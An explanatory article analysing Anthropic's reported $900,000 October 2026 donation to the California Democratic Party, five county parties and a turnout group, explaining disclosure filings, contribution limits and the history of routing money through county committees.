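# Anthropic's $900,000 donation to California Democrats in October 2026: how to trace it and judge it

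## The donation, the donor and the recipients

On Friday, October 30, 2026, the artificial intelligence company Anthropic disclosed $900,000 in political gifts in California. The state's Democratic Party received $525,000, and five of its county organizations received $45,000 each. The remaining $150,000 went to a statewide group that does get-out-the-vote work, which means trying to get likely supporters to vote rather than trying to change people's minds. The midterm elections were four days away, on Tuesday, November 3. Californians were electing members of Congress, a governor, all 80 members of the State Assembly and half of the State Senate, and voting on a long list of ballot measures.

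| Recipient | Amount | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Democratic Party | $525,000 | 58% |
| Statewide get-out-the-vote group | $150,000 | 17% |
| San Francisco county party | $45,000 | 5% |
| San Mateo county party | $45,000 | 5% |
| Orange county party | $45,000 | 5% |
| Fresno county party | $45,000 | 5% |
| Siskiyou county party | $45,000 | 5% |
| Total | $900,000 | 100% |

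October 30 is the date of Anthropic's report, and not necessarily the date of the payments.

The five equal sums of $45,000 are the oddest entries in the table. Orange County, south of Los Angeles, had about 3.2 million residents at the 2020 census, while Siskiyou County, on the Oregon border, had about 44,000. The money comes to roughly a dollar per resident in Siskiyou and less than a cent and a half in Orange, so it was not divided in proportion to voters. Each sum is a little below the $49,000 a year that one donor may give to a party account for state candidates, which may explain the amount but not the choice of these five counties.

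Anthropic appears not to have publicly explained the gifts. Earlier in the year, it did explain a much larger donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safeguards. In a post about that donation, Anthropic described policies it favored, including tighter export controls on advanced chips, and presented the money as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

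That difference is weak evidence for any motive, creditable or not. California requires donors to report gifts of this size but not to explain them, and a contribution to a party doesn't come with a policy program that a company would naturally publish alongside it. Because Anthropic has not explained the donation, anyone who states its reason as fact is guessing.

### The donor

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Its legal name is Anthropic PBC, which stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Sos (2026), in *Anthropic to give $50M to charity, as it seeks $1.3 trillion valuation*, reported that in November 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, at a target valuation of $1.3 trillion.

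The $900,000 donation is tiny next to that valuation, at about seven cents for every $100,000. A valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, not cash it can spend, but the donation is also small next to the charitable gift in the headline of Sos's article, which is more than fifty times as large.

The size of the donation is a poor measure of how much Anthropic cared about the result. Giving $900,000 would be a sacrifice for a small business or a private citizen, and would suggest strong feeling. A company as large as Anthropic could give that much out of conviction or calculation, or because somebody asked.

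### What the recipients do

The Democratic Party in California consists of legally separate committees, each with its own bank accounts and reports. The California Democratic Party works statewide. It endorses candidates and gives some of them money, campaigns on ballot measures, and pays for voter registration and get-out-the-vote work.

The endorsements carry more weight in California than in most states because of its primary system. All candidates for a legislative seat run on one primary ballot, and the top two go on to November whatever their party. Two Democrats can therefore compete for the same seat, and the party's endorsement distinguishes between them. It does not guarantee a win. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) describes the contest in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. The party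 had endorsed Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and her internal polling put her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, the Cerritos city councilmember Mark Pulido. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, and Pulido is now on his way to the Capitol.

The California Democratic Party spends a good deal of its money on ballot measures. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces California's campaign finance law, publishes the top ten donors to each large committee for or against a state measure. According to lists the FPPC (2026) updated on November 18, the party gave these committees a little over $8.2 million. About $7.4 million of that went to committees opposing Proposition 39, a measure on voter identification and citizenship checks. Most of the rest supported Proposition 3, which extends an existing tax on high incomes to fund schools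 and health care. The total could be higher, since the lists include only ten donors per committee.

Anthropic's $525,000 is about 6% of that one part of the party's budget. The party would have noticed a gift of that size, but its campaign did not depend on it. It was not unusual for the party to take money from a company. The FPPC lists Kalshi, which runs a market for bets on future events, among the party's top donors, along with the political committee of the California Teachers Association. These figures do not show which of the party's payments Anthropic's money funded.

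A county party, legally a county central committee, does similar work on a smaller scale. It endorses candidates in local races, including those for city council and school board where the ballot shows no party labels. It also recruits volunteers and organizes phone calls and door-knocking to get supporters to vote. The state party does not own it, so the $45,000 for the Fresno county party does not automatically go to the California Democratic Party, although committees may transfer money to one another within legal limits. The $45,000 must matter much more to some of the five county parties than to others. It is probably a large part of a year's budget in Siskiyou, but more likely a useful addition in San Francisco or Orange.

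### Contributions and independent expenditures

All the gifts in the table are contributions, meaning money given to a candidate, party or political committee, which then decides how to spend it. Giving the money let Anthropic choose the recipients, but not the advertisements, districts or candidates they would spend it on. A donor may have an understanding with a recipient about where the money will go, but a contribution alone is not evidence of one.

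An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate's campaign. The spender controls the message and the target. The law treats this spending very differently from contributions to a candidate, as Johnson and Kimelman (2026) explained in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*. An individual may give a candidate for the California Legislature at most $5,900 per election, while independent expenditures have no state limit. The theory is that a candidate is more likely to owe a favor for money given to the campaign than for advertising the campaign neither requested nor controlled. Critics of independent expenditures doubt this, because they expect candidates to remember who helped them.

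The candidate limit largely explains why large donors give elsewhere. One hundred legislative seats were on the November ballot. A donor who gave the full $5,900 to one candidate for every seat would have spent $590,000, about two-thirds of Anthropic's $900,000. Anyone who wants to spend more than that on state legislative politics has to use parties, ballot measure committees or independent expenditures.

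Other technology companies spent heavily on independent expenditures in 2026. Wolffe found that two new committees spent millions to help moderate Democrats defeat more left-leaning ones, with Grow California spending $24 million and California Leads $17 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper were the main funders of Grow California, and Meta and Google supplied most of the money for California Leads. In the Assembly District 67 race, Pulido's own campaign spent about $600,000, a small fraction of what outside groups spent for his benefit.

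A payment from Google to California Leads is a contribution because Google gives the money to a committee. The committee's later spending is independent because the committee is separate from the candidates. A party is not separate from its candidates by default. It can plan and share voter lists with them, and it can also give them money directly, which an independent expenditure committee exists to avoid. A contribution to a party therefore gives the donor less control over the message than an independent expenditure does, but it puts the money closer to the people who will hold office. People disagree about which of the two should worry a voter more, and the dollar amounts alone do not settle the question.

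### Why a company could give the money

California allows companies to give their own funds to parties and to candidates for state office. About half the states allow this, some with limits and some without. Meta has published a list of its corporate gifts from 2013 to 2023 to candidates and committees "in states that permit them". The list includes $5,000 to the Republican Party of Florida.

Federal law is stricter and bars a company from giving any of its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. Companies usually get around the ban by forming a political action committee, which collects voluntary gifts from employees and passes them on to candidates. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the committee will donate to candidates of both parties, and each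 employee may give it at most $5,000 a year.

AnthroPAC gives federal candidates money pooled from individual employees who chose to contribute, while the $900,000 given in California was the company's own money.

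## Reading the disclosure filing

Anthropic had to report the $900,000 under its own name because it was the company's own money. The party committees that received money also had to report it. Most large gifts to a party in California therefore appear in two records, one from the donor and one from the recipient. Anyone can compare them in the Secretary of State's online database, long known as Cal-Access.

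CalMatters' *How we classified nearly $900 million in contributions* (2026) covers the money that individuals, companies and political committees gave in California in the 2025–2026 election cycle. Anthropic's $900,000 gift is about a thousandth of that total.

### Who files what

A company becomes a major donor when its gifts to state and local candidates, parties, ballot measure committees and other political committees reach $10,000 in a calendar year. According to Inside Political Law, a blog by the law firm Covington, one gift can now be enough, because contribution limits have risen while the threshold has stayed at $10,000. Each of Anthropic's seven gifts was large enough to reach the threshold on its own. Gifts from entities under the same control generally count together, so a company usually can't avoid the rule by dividing its gifts among subsidiaries.

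Three forms matter for this gift.

| Form | Who files it | What it contains | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form 497, the late contribution report | The donor and, for gifts to a party, the party committee too | Gifts totaling $1,000 or more in the 90 days before an election | 24 hours |
| Form 461, the major donor's periodic report | The donor | All its state and local gifts from July 1 to December 31 | February 1, 2027 |
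| Form 460, the recipient committee's periodic report | The committees that received the money | Money received and money spent since the last report | February 1, 2027 |

The 24-hour rule applied from August 5 through election day, November 3, according to the FPPC's *Filing Schedule for State Major Donor Committees* (2025). For most of that period, a donor whose deadline falls on a Saturday or Sunday may wait until Monday to file. Churchwell (2025), in *2025 Filing Requirements and Contribution Limits for California “Major Donors”*, explains that this extension does not apply to gifts made on the Friday, Saturday or Sunday before the election.

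| Gift made on | Form 497 due by |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, October 23 | Monday, October 26 |
| Thursday, October 29 | Friday, October 30 |
| Friday, October 30 | Saturday, October 31 |
| Saturday, October 31 | Sunday, November 1 |
| Monday, November 2 | Tuesday, November 3 (election day) |

The penalties for missing a deadline are light. The FPPC schedule sets a fine of $10 a day for a late report, or $20 if the donor must file both on paper and online, and a possible penalty of $5,000 per violation for not filing at all. The FPPC closed one case with a warning letter to a donor who had failed to file four Form 461s on time for the years 2021 to 2023. These fines would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so bad publicity is probably the stronger reason to file on time. The recipients' own reports make an omission easy to spot.

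### Finding the gift and matching the two sides

The first step is to search for the donor by its legal name, Anthropic PBC. The search should turn up more than the $900,000, because the FPPC lists the company as giving $500,000 to a ballot measure committee in the same election, apparently one supporting Proposition 1, a housing measure. The list gives only each donor's total, so it doesn't show when Anthropic paid.

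A search for a company's name may miss some of its money. On the same list, Meta's $602,000 appears under a committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. A thorough search also covers any committee the company funds and the names of its founders and executives, who may give as individuals.

Anthropic's report should have a line for each gift. Form 497 has a section for contributions made, with spaces for the date, the amount and the recipient's name, address and committee number. It also has a space for a candidate or ballot measure, if the gift relates to one.

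The recipients' reports are the next to check. The FPPC's *Filing Schedule for Political Party Committees* (2025) requires a party committee to file its own Form 497 within 24 hours of receiving $1,000 or more from a single source. The California Democratic Party and the five county parties should each have filed one, and the Anthropic entries in those six reports should add up to $750,000.

The dates may differ slightly because a donor reports when it made the gift and a committee reports when it received it. A mailed check can therefore appear a few days later in the committee's report. A difference in the amounts, or a gift that appears in only one report, deserves more attention. The usual explanation is a clerical error or a report that has not come in yet, and a reader should rule those out before suspecting anything worse.

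The last step is to look for amendments. A committee can correct a Form 497 by filing a new version. A September 2026 draft revision of the FPPC's *497 24-hour/10-day Contribution Report Instructions* requires the new version to show the original report's number and the reason for the change. Someone who misses that number could count the same gift twice.

Double counting is the most likely mistake in this kind of search, even if no report is amended. The FPPC instructions require committees to list late contributions again in their next regular report. Once all the reports are filed, the $45,000 for the Fresno county party should appear four times: in Anthropic's Forms 497 and 461 and in the county party's Forms 497 and 460. Adding up every entry for all seven gifts could give a total of $3.45 million instead of $900,000.

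### What Anthropic filed, and when it paid

The October 30 report was almost certainly a Form 497. Anthropic had to use that form for the party gifts, and its next Form 461 covers a period that doesn't end until December 31.

The exact date of each payment is unconfirmed, but the reporting deadlines narrow it down. If Anthropic filed on time, it made the party gifts on Thursday, October 29, or Friday, October 30. A gift made on Wednesday had to be reported by Thursday, so an earlier date on the form would mean that Anthropic reported that gift late.

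The payment, made on October 29 or 30, became public before election day, as the law intends. But California mails a ballot to every registered voter about a month before the election, and many people had already voted by then. If Anthropic had given the money in early October, the 24-hour rule would have made it public while most voters still had their ballots. The late date is consistent with the company wanting less scrutiny, but equally consistent with the party asking for money in the last week, when campaigns usually ask for it. Readers can't tell from the filing which explanation is right.

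### Why "$900,000 to Democrats" is loose

The gifts to party committees add up as follows:

$525,000 + (5 × $45,000) = $750,000

Anthropic gave $750,000 of the $900,000 to Democratic Party committees. The other $150,000 went to a get-out-the-vote group, which is not a party committee.

The looser version may also be misleading, depending on the group. Some turnout groups contact only people likely to vote for one party, so a gift to them helps that party much as a direct gift would. Others try to raise turnout among young people or in neighborhoods where few people vote, regardless of party. The group's name is unconfirmed, so putting it in either category would be a guess. The name should be on Anthropic's Form 497, next to the amount.

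The October 30 report includes the $150,000, which is a little surprising. The 24-hour rule for major donors covers gifts to party committees and gifts made to, or in connection with, a candidate or measure on the ballot. A gift to a group that does general turnout work would normally fit neither category, so Anthropic could have waited to report it on the Form 461 due in February. The group may have been working for a particular candidate or ballot measure, or Anthropic's lawyers may have reported more than they had to, which is a common precaution. An entry in the space for a candidate or measure on Form 497 would suggest the first explanation, while a blank would favor the second.

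Anthropic's own report may be the only public record of the $150,000 gift until February, leaving no second record to check it against. The FPPC's *Filing Schedule for State General Purpose Recipient Committees* (2025) covers political committees that are not parties and don't exist for a single candidate or measure, and the group is probably one of these. Unlike parties, these committees don't have to report gifts within 24 hours of receiving them. Inside Political Law reassures donors that their reports reveal nothing the recipients won't also disclose, which is true eventually, but the recipient's disclosure can come later than the donor's.

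### What the filings leave out

These forms don't show the donor's reasons, who asked for the money, who at Anthropic approved it, or what the company and the party said to each other beforehand. They also wouldn't show whether anyone promised something in return for the gift or refused to.

Readers also cannot trace the donation to its final use. Party committees must report their larger payments to candidates, and their independent expenditures, within 24 hours during the election period, so readers can see much of what the California Democratic Party bought in the last days of the campaign. But money in an account is interchangeable. If the party received $525,000 from Anthropic on Thursday and spent $2 million on advertising on Friday, nobody could say whose dollars paid for which advertisement. People often read too much into these records by matching a gift to a payment because the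 dates are close. The rules on what each account may pay for are somewhat better evidence of how a gift was used.

Filings don't show the conditions attached to a gift either. For example, many news outlets assumed that Anthropic's donation to Public First Action would fund the group's allied super PACs (federal committees that can spend without limit). Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later reported that the donation came with a restriction against that use, which neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed. Transformer admitted that it had made the same assumption. Federal filings were little help at that point because they showed only one $50,000 contribution from Public First Action to one of the three super PACs, although the three had already reported spending $3.48 million.

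That mistake made Anthropic look more involved in elections than the terms of its gift allowed. Missing information can also make a donor look less involved, especially when the money goes through a nonprofit, because nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors. But in California, according to Churchwell, a nonprofit that uses donations or membership dues for state and local political contributions must file as a political committee once it gives more than $50,000 in 12 months, or more than $100,000 in four consecutive calendar years. It may then have to name the people and companies that funded it.

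Donors can stay anonymous below those amounts, and so can those who fund a nonprofit's research or its advertisements about an issue that don't mention a candidate or a ballot measure. Anthropic could have made such gifts in California in 2026 without any of them appearing in the state's campaign records. There is no evidence that it did, but finding only the reported gifts doesn't rule it out. The same is true of every other company that gives to politics, including Anthropic's rivals.

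### The reports due in February

The recipients' last regular reports before the election were due on October 22 and covered the period through October 17. If Anthropic paid at the end of October, the donation will first appear in the Form 460s due on February 1, 2027, 90 days after the election. The usual deadline is January 31, but that is a Sunday in 2027.

Anthropic's Form 461 is due the same day and will list all its state and local political gifts from July through December. It will show whether the company gave anything after October 30 or gave to other committees outside the 24-hour rule. Until then, the $900,000 Anthropic disclosed on one day shows only that its total for the second half of the year is at least that much.

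The get-out-the-vote group's Form 460, if it files one, should be the most informative of the February reports. It would show when the group received the $150,000 and list its other large donors, which would help show whether the group is effectively part of the Democratic campaign. It would also list the group's spending, so a reader could see how much of its budget the $150,000 made up.

The county parties' reports will include the cash each had left on December 31. That figure will be most useful for Siskiyou, where the party had at most a few days to spend $45,000 before the election. If the party still has most of that amount at the end of the year, the gift probably did little for the November campaign there, whatever Anthropic intended.

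## Checking the gift against the limits and following it through the party

Judging by the amounts alone, California law allowed all seven of Anthropic's gifts. How much of the money could have reached candidates is harder to determine, but state limits cap the amount from the gifts to party committees at $274,000. The history of California's county parties helps explain why a donor would split money among several of them.

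### The state limits

The FPPC's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* gives the figures for 2025 and 2026. These are the ones that bear on Anthropic's donation:

| Giver | Recipient | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A donor | Candidate for the Assembly or State Senate | $5,900 per election |
| A donor | Political committee, other than a party, that gives to state candidates | $9,800 a year |
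| A donor | A party's candidate account | $49,000 a year |
| A donor | A party's non-candidate account | None |
| A party | Candidate for the Assembly or State Senate | None |
| A party | Candidate for city or county office, where there is no local limit | $5,900 per election |

The primary and the general election count separately, and a company shares its limits with its affiliates.

The $49,000 limit covers only money that a party uses to support candidates for state office. A party may accept more from the same donor if it uses the excess for something else. It therefore keeps a candidate account for supporting state candidates and a non-candidate account for other spending, such as ballot measure campaigns, voter registration and rent.

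The limit applies to each committee separately, and the FPPC counts the state central committee and every county central committee as party committees. A donor can therefore give $49,000 to the state party's candidate account and another $49,000 to a county party's. These committees can then give any amount to a candidate for the Legislature. A county party can give $500,000 to a State Senate candidate at the other end of California, but only $5,900 to a candidate for supervisor in its own county if the county hasn't set a limit itself.

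These rules come from Proposition 34, which legislators wrote and voters approved in November 2000. Until then donors could give candidates any amount, and checks for $100,000 were not uncommon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Campaign Reflects New Influence of Local Panels* (2004). Proposition 34 also repealed Proposition 208, a much stricter measure that voters had passed in 1996 but courts had blocked. Proposition 208 set limits of $250 on gifts to legislative candidates and $5,000 on gifts to parties.

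The party limit is in section 85303 of the Government Code. Counsel Stack's *California § 85303* still lists the original figure of $25,000 a year, which the state adjusts for inflation. The limit had reached $26,600 by 2004 and $27,900 by 2006. It also applies to money that a party spends "at the behest of a candidate", so a candidate can't avoid it by asking the party to pay for a mailing to registered Democrats from the non-candidate account.

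### Applying the limits to Anthropic's gifts

| Recipient | Anthropic's gift | Most that could go to state candidates | Least that had to go elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Democratic Party | $525,000 | $49,000 | $476,000 |
| Five county parties, $45,000 each | $225,000 | $225,000 | $0 |
| All six party committees | $750,000 | $274,000 | $476,000 |

A $45,000 gift is under the $49,000 limit, so a county party may put all of it in its candidate account. The state party could put at most $49,000 of its $525,000 gift, Anthropic's largest, in its own candidate account. More than 90% of that gift therefore had to be spent on something other than contributions to state candidates.

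As a result, the county gifts make up 82% of the money that could have gone on to candidates, though they are 30% of what Anthropic gave to the party committees.

A single candidate could lawfully have received the whole $274,000, because parties can give legislative candidates unlimited amounts. That is 46 times the $5,900 that Anthropic could have given the same candidate directly for the November election. It would also be a large sum in most legislative races. California lets candidates who accept a voluntary spending ceiling buy space for a statement in voters' sample ballots. The ceiling for an Assembly candidate in the general election is $1,373,000, so $274,000 would cover a fifth of the spending allowed under it.

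The $274,000 is a maximum, and the real figure could be zero. To reach it, all six committees would have had to put as much of Anthropic's money as they could into their candidate accounts and then spend it on candidates. The maximum would be lower if Anthropic had given to any of these accounts earlier in 2026, since the limit covers the whole calendar year.

The $150,000 for the get-out-the-vote group adds at most $9,800 to the sum, because the group may use no more than that of Anthropic's money for contributions to state candidates. The gift adds nothing if the group only does turnout work.

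### What federal law adds

California's limits let the state party spend $476,000 of Anthropic's gift on anything except state candidates, but federal law largely rules out spending it on get-out-the-vote work, which would otherwise seem an obvious use in the last week of a campaign.

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, often called McCain–Feingold, stopped the national parties from taking company money. State and local parties may still take it where state law allows, but the Act restricts how they can use it when candidates for Congress are on the same ballot. Every Californian had a House race on the ballot in November 2026.

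The restricted work is called federal election activity, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on it. It covers:

- voter registration in the 120 days before a federal election
- get-out-the-vote work, identifying likely supporters, and general advertising for the party, in an election with a federal candidate on the ballot
- public communications that promote or attack a named federal candidate
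- the pay of employees who spend more than a quarter of their working time in a month on federal elections

A state or county party normally has to pay for all of this with federal money, meaning gifts that comply with federal limits and don't come from companies or unions. There is one exception, named after Senator Carl Levin of Michigan. A party committee may set up an account for "Levin funds", which can include company money, and use it for part of the cost of voter registration and get-out-the-vote work. The conditions are strict:

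- A donor can give at most $10,000 a year to each committee's Levin account.
- Each committee has to raise its own Levin funds and can't get them from another party committee.
- The work can't refer to a particular federal candidate.
- The committee has to pay a share of the cost with federal money. The minimum is 15% in a year when neither the presidency nor a Senate seat is on the state's ballot, as in California in 2026.

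A committee that received $10,000 in Levin funds from Anthropic would therefore have to add at least $1,765 in federal money, to fund $11,765 of turnout work. Together, the six party committees could have put at most $60,000 of Anthropic's money into Levin accounts, or 8% of the $750,000. Any money they used this way could not also go to state candidates.

The party could still lawfully spend the rest in many ways. It could campaign against Proposition 39, the voter identification measure on which it spent most of its ballot measure money, or pay for independent expenditures in state races. It could also send mail about a ballot measure that ended with a brief reminder to vote on November 3, because FEC rules don't treat such a reminder as get-out-the-vote work. But it could not take $525,000 from a company on Thursday and spend it on vans and phone banks that weekend.

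These restrictions on turnout work apply to party committees but not to independent groups, so a company that wants to pay for turnout in a federal election year has a good legal reason to give to a group outside the party. This may be why Anthropic's donation included a seventh gift of $150,000 to a group that was not a party committee. That is only an inference from the rules, and Anthropic might have given the money simply because the group asked.

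Federal law also bars members of Congress and candidates for Congress from asking a company for gifts like the $525,000 to the party. If anyone asked Anthropic for that money, it should have been a party official or someone in state politics.

The separation of federal and state money also limits the common argument that any gift to a party frees up other money for whatever the party wants. Anthropic's gift could free up other state money, such as money set aside for ballot measures, but it could not replace the federal money the party needs for most of its turnout work.

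### How county parties became a route to distant races

Donors have a reason to give through parties because the limit is $49,000 instead of $5,900, and a reason to use several committees because each has its own limit. A donor who gave the maximum to the candidate accounts of one party's state committee and its 58 county committees would give 59 × $49,000, or $2,891,000, in one year. The committees could lawfully pass all of it to one Assembly candidate if they had no agreement with the donor to do so. No donor is known to have gone that far, but donors began using the method on a smaller scale almost as soon as Proposition 34 took effect.

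Shortly before the November 2002 election, 21st Century Insurance Group gave nearly $1 million to the state Republican Party and 15 of its county committees, which passed the money on to candidates in some of the closest legislative races. According to the Los Angeles Times, voters did not learn the source until January 2003 because the company gave the money one day after a period of slower disclosure began. The gifts averaged about $60,000 per committee, and three of the county committees, in Butte, Kern and San Joaquin counties, later admitted exceeding the $25,000 limit on money for candidates. Each paid a $10,000 fine.

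Nobody fined a committee for the method itself. By 2004 both parties were using it, and county committees that had rarely received large gifts collected nearly $10 million. At least $2.5 million of that went to the most contested legislative races. The Sacramento County Democratic committee raised nearly $1 million and gave $20,000 each to Assembly candidates in Santa Barbara and Fresno and $25,000 to an incumbent from Hanford. Its treasurer, Virginia Moose, said that staff of the Assembly speaker, Fabian Núñez, told her who should get the checks.

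Her account is the best evidence of how the system worked from the inside. The county party was legally independent and its officers signed the checks, but the Assembly leadership chose the recipients. A donor to the Sacramento committee was in effect giving to the speaker's campaign effort.

Two years later the sums were larger. Capitol Weekly's *Parties use county, state committees to skirt donation caps* (2006) found that the two parties had moved more than $10 million through state and county committees. Party money was often most of what candidates in close races raised. Cathleen Galgiani, a Democrat running for a Central Valley Assembly seat, received $1.425 million from party committees, including $650,000 from San Diego and $625,000 from Sacramento. In San Diego County, the Democratic challenger Maxine Sherard raised $842,000, more than $700,000 of it from party committees.

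Republican county party money was more local. State Senator Jeff Denham received over $1 million from county parties, more than 85% of it from areas he represented. But Assemblywoman Nicole Parra, the Democrat from Hanford, received $780,000 through county committees, none of it from counties in her district.

Some of the busiest committees belonged to counties with little money of their own. The Democratic committees in Stanislaus and San Luis Obispo counties together spent more than $1 million in 2006, though in the three previous election cycles they had spent too little to have to file state reports. The Assembly Democrats were using four county committees for donations in 2006.

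The amounts donors gave fit this closely. The limit in 2006 was $27,900 per committee, and four gifts of that size come to $111,600. Capitol Weekly found that an insurer, a teachers' union and an engineers' union had each given four county committees more than $110,000 in total. Assemblyman Alberto Torrico, who chaired a committee, gave exactly $111,600. Legislators competing for influence within their party had reason to take part, and every current or would-be member of the speaker's leadership team gave.

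Anthropic's five gifts of $45,000 look very much like this. Each is a little below the $49,000 limit, and they went to parties in counties with almost nothing in common. This is also the best available explanation for the gift to Siskiyou County, where Democrats rarely have a chance of winning a seat in the Legislature. Siskiyou's party has the same limit as any other, so it is as useful as a much larger party to anyone who needs another candidate account.

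The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's money took this route. A rural party might have asked for help with its own work, or Anthropic might have wanted to support both urban and rural counties. If other large donors gave similar amounts to the same five parties at about the same time, somebody was probably giving donors a list. If the Siskiyou party also sent large checks to candidates hundreds of miles away, its account was almost certainly being used to pass donors' money to them.

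### Earmarking and the charge of a loophole

Section 85704 of the Government Code bars earmarking, which means giving money to one committee, such as a party, on the understanding that it will go to a particular candidate, unless the arrangement is fully disclosed. Disclosure would defeat the purpose for most donors because it would identify the gift as one from the donor to the candidate, and the $5,900 limit should then apply.

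Under the rule, money is earmarked only if there is an agreement about a particular candidate. A donor who tells a county party to pass $45,000 to a named Senate candidate, and gets a promise that it will, has earmarked the money, while one who gives $45,000 knowing that party leaders will send it wherever the race is close has not. The difference is clear in law but can be very small in practice. In 2006 Denham's campaign manager said that only two State Senate races were seriously contested, so a donor to the right county party could guess where the money would go without discussing it.

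Critics have therefore called the system a loophole from the start. Robert Stern, who ran the Center for Governmental Studies in Los Angeles, called Proposition 34 "fake reform" and said voters had been fooled. Ned Wigglesworth of the campaign finance group Common Cause argued that its drafters had meant to send money through the parties all along. The arithmetic supports the critics at least on the effect, because a $5,900 limit means little to a donor who can legally put many times that amount within a candidate's reach.

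Capitol Weekly's *Campaigns use unlimited cash despite contribution limits* described another way around the limits during the 2006 campaign. Party committees paid for advertisements that praised or attacked a candidate without telling anyone how to vote. The law did not treat these as spending on the race, so donors could fund them with gifts of any size. An Indian tribe that runs casinos gave $450,000 to the Republican committee in Riverside County, which hired a candidate's own chief strategist to make advertisements against her opponent. Money from outside a candidate's account could therefore help the candidate a great deal. But parties had to stop these advertisements 45 days before the election, so a gift in the last days of October would have come too late to pay for them.

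The parties argue in their defense that they exist to support candidates. Lloyd Levine, a Democratic assemblyman, said that the limits were meant to restrain special interests, and that a party giving to its own candidate "is not a special interest exerting influence". This argument has some merit. A party combines money from many donors and wants to win seats, so it has little reason to care which candidate a donor likes. If it sends $200,000 to a candidate, she may not know that $45,000 of it came from an AI company.

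Operatives in both parties also offered a less principled defense, which was that the other side did it too and they would be at a disadvantage if they stopped. Mark Leno, then a Democratic assemblyman from San Francisco, gave $114,000 to county committees in 2006 while saying the whole system was broken and that he favored public funding of campaigns. Scott Baugh, who had opposed Proposition 34 as Assembly Republican leader, raised $1.3 million for the Orange County Republican Party in 2004 and directed $380,000 of it to four candidates. He thought limits only made money harder to follow and that the state should rely on fast disclosure instead.

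The party defense is strongest against the worry that a donor will buy a particular candidate, because the party chooses which candidates get the money unless there is a secret agreement. It is much weaker against the worry that large donors will gain influence over the people who make that choice. If Moose's account of 2004 is typical, those people are the leaders of the Legislature, who also have the most power over which bills become law.

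Disclosure has improved a good deal since then. In 2006, donors to county parties could stay hidden for three weeks in the middle of the campaign, and during those weeks the prison guards' union gave more than $85,000 to two Democratic committees. The 24-hour rule now closes that gap. The limits still work as they did in 2002, apart from adjustments for inflation.

### The five county parties in 2026

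San Francisco has the best-documented finances of the five. Yang (2026), in *San Francisco Democrats are richest local party, per capita, in California*, reported that the party had raised $850,100 in the year to September 1, or about $256,000 for every 100,000 registered Democrats. The first version of the article put the number of registered Democrats at just over 530,000, which would give only about $160,000 per 100,000. Mission Local (2026), the news site that published it, later changed the number to 332,000. With that figure the calculation works:

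$850,100 ÷ 332,000 × 100,000 ≈ $256,000

The $256,000 was right all along, and the wrong number was probably the city's total of registered voters of all parties.

Anthropic's $45,000 is about 5% of what the San Francisco party had raised by then. Three other donors gave about 60%. Neighbors for a Better San Francisco, a group backed by real estate and technology money, gave $189,000. Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also helped fund Grow California, gave $181,000. SF Believes, a committee that allies of Mayor Daniel Lurie set up, gave $139,000.

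These three gifts are much larger than Anthropic's, but they could not help state candidates much more. At most $49,000 of each could go into the party's candidate account, so at least $362,000 of the $509,000 total had to go elsewhere. Anthropic's $45,000 could help a State Senate candidate almost as much as Larsen's $181,000.

The San Francisco party also has a record of helping State Senate candidates in other parts of California. CalMatters' *San Francisco Democratic Party*, a page in a database of political money, lists these contributions:

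| Year | Candidate | Total from the San Francisco party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Melissa Hurtado | $70,000 |
| 2018 | Thomas Umberg | $15,000 |
| 2020 | Josh Newman | $178,130 |
| 2020 | Dave Min | $20,000 |
| 2020 | Susan Talamantes Eggman | $20,000 |
| 2022 | Melissa Hurtado | $250,000 |
| 2022 | Catherine Blakespear | $110,000 |
| 2024 | Josh Newman | $245,000 |

That comes to about $908,000 over four elections, and none of these candidates was running in San Francisco. Hurtado ran in the southern Central Valley, and Newman, Min and Umberg ran in Orange County. Blakespear's district is on the coast north of San Diego, and Eggman's was around Stockton. So the pattern from 2004 and 2006 still held in at least one of the parties Anthropic chose.

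It's unclear whether the San Francisco party did the same in 2026. It had an obvious opportunity, since the seats that Hurtado and Blakespear won in 2022 were up for election again. Money arriving at the end of October wouldn't necessarily have been too late. The party made both of its 2018 contributions on October 31, six days before the election, and sent Newman $51,930 on October 29, 2020, five days before the election. But most of the money in 2022 and 2024 went out earlier, with the largest checks in late August.

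The party had also recently changed its bylaws so that it could oppose Proposition 40, a billionaire tax that the state party supported. Mission Local expected opponents of the tax to give to the party, which could then pay for mail listing its endorsements. Money for that purpose doesn't need to go through the candidate account, so a donor who mainly cared about Proposition 40 would have had no reason to stop at $45,000.

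Anthropic also has a personal connection to the San Francisco party through Michael Lai, a party member who works for the company as a government liaison, a job that Mission Local described as lobbying. This is weak evidence that the connection influenced the gift. Nothing shows that Lai asked for the money or took part in the decision, and four county parties without a known connection of this kind received the same amount.

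On June 30 the San Francisco party had more than $556,000 in the bank, or about $167,000 per 100,000 registered Democrats. Among the major counties, only Fresno and San Mateo had more per registered Democrat, so three of the five county parties Anthropic gave to were the three with the most cash per Democrat. These choices make more sense for a donor, or somebody advising one, who wanted parties with the staff and experience to handle large sums than for a donor who wanted to help poor county parties.

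Orange County is different because its party has close legislative races in or near the county. The party could spend money on state candidates nearby, much as Baugh's Republican committee may have done there in 2004.

Siskiyou is the hardest choice to explain by local need. The San Francisco party raised more per resident than any other local party in California, a little under a dollar by September 1. Siskiyou has about 44,000 residents, so its Democratic Party must have raised less than roughly $43,000 in the same eight months. Anthropic's single gift was larger than that. A party that small could hardly have hired people and spent $45,000 on its own voters between October 30 and November 3, but it could have written a check to a candidate elsewhere in a few minutes.

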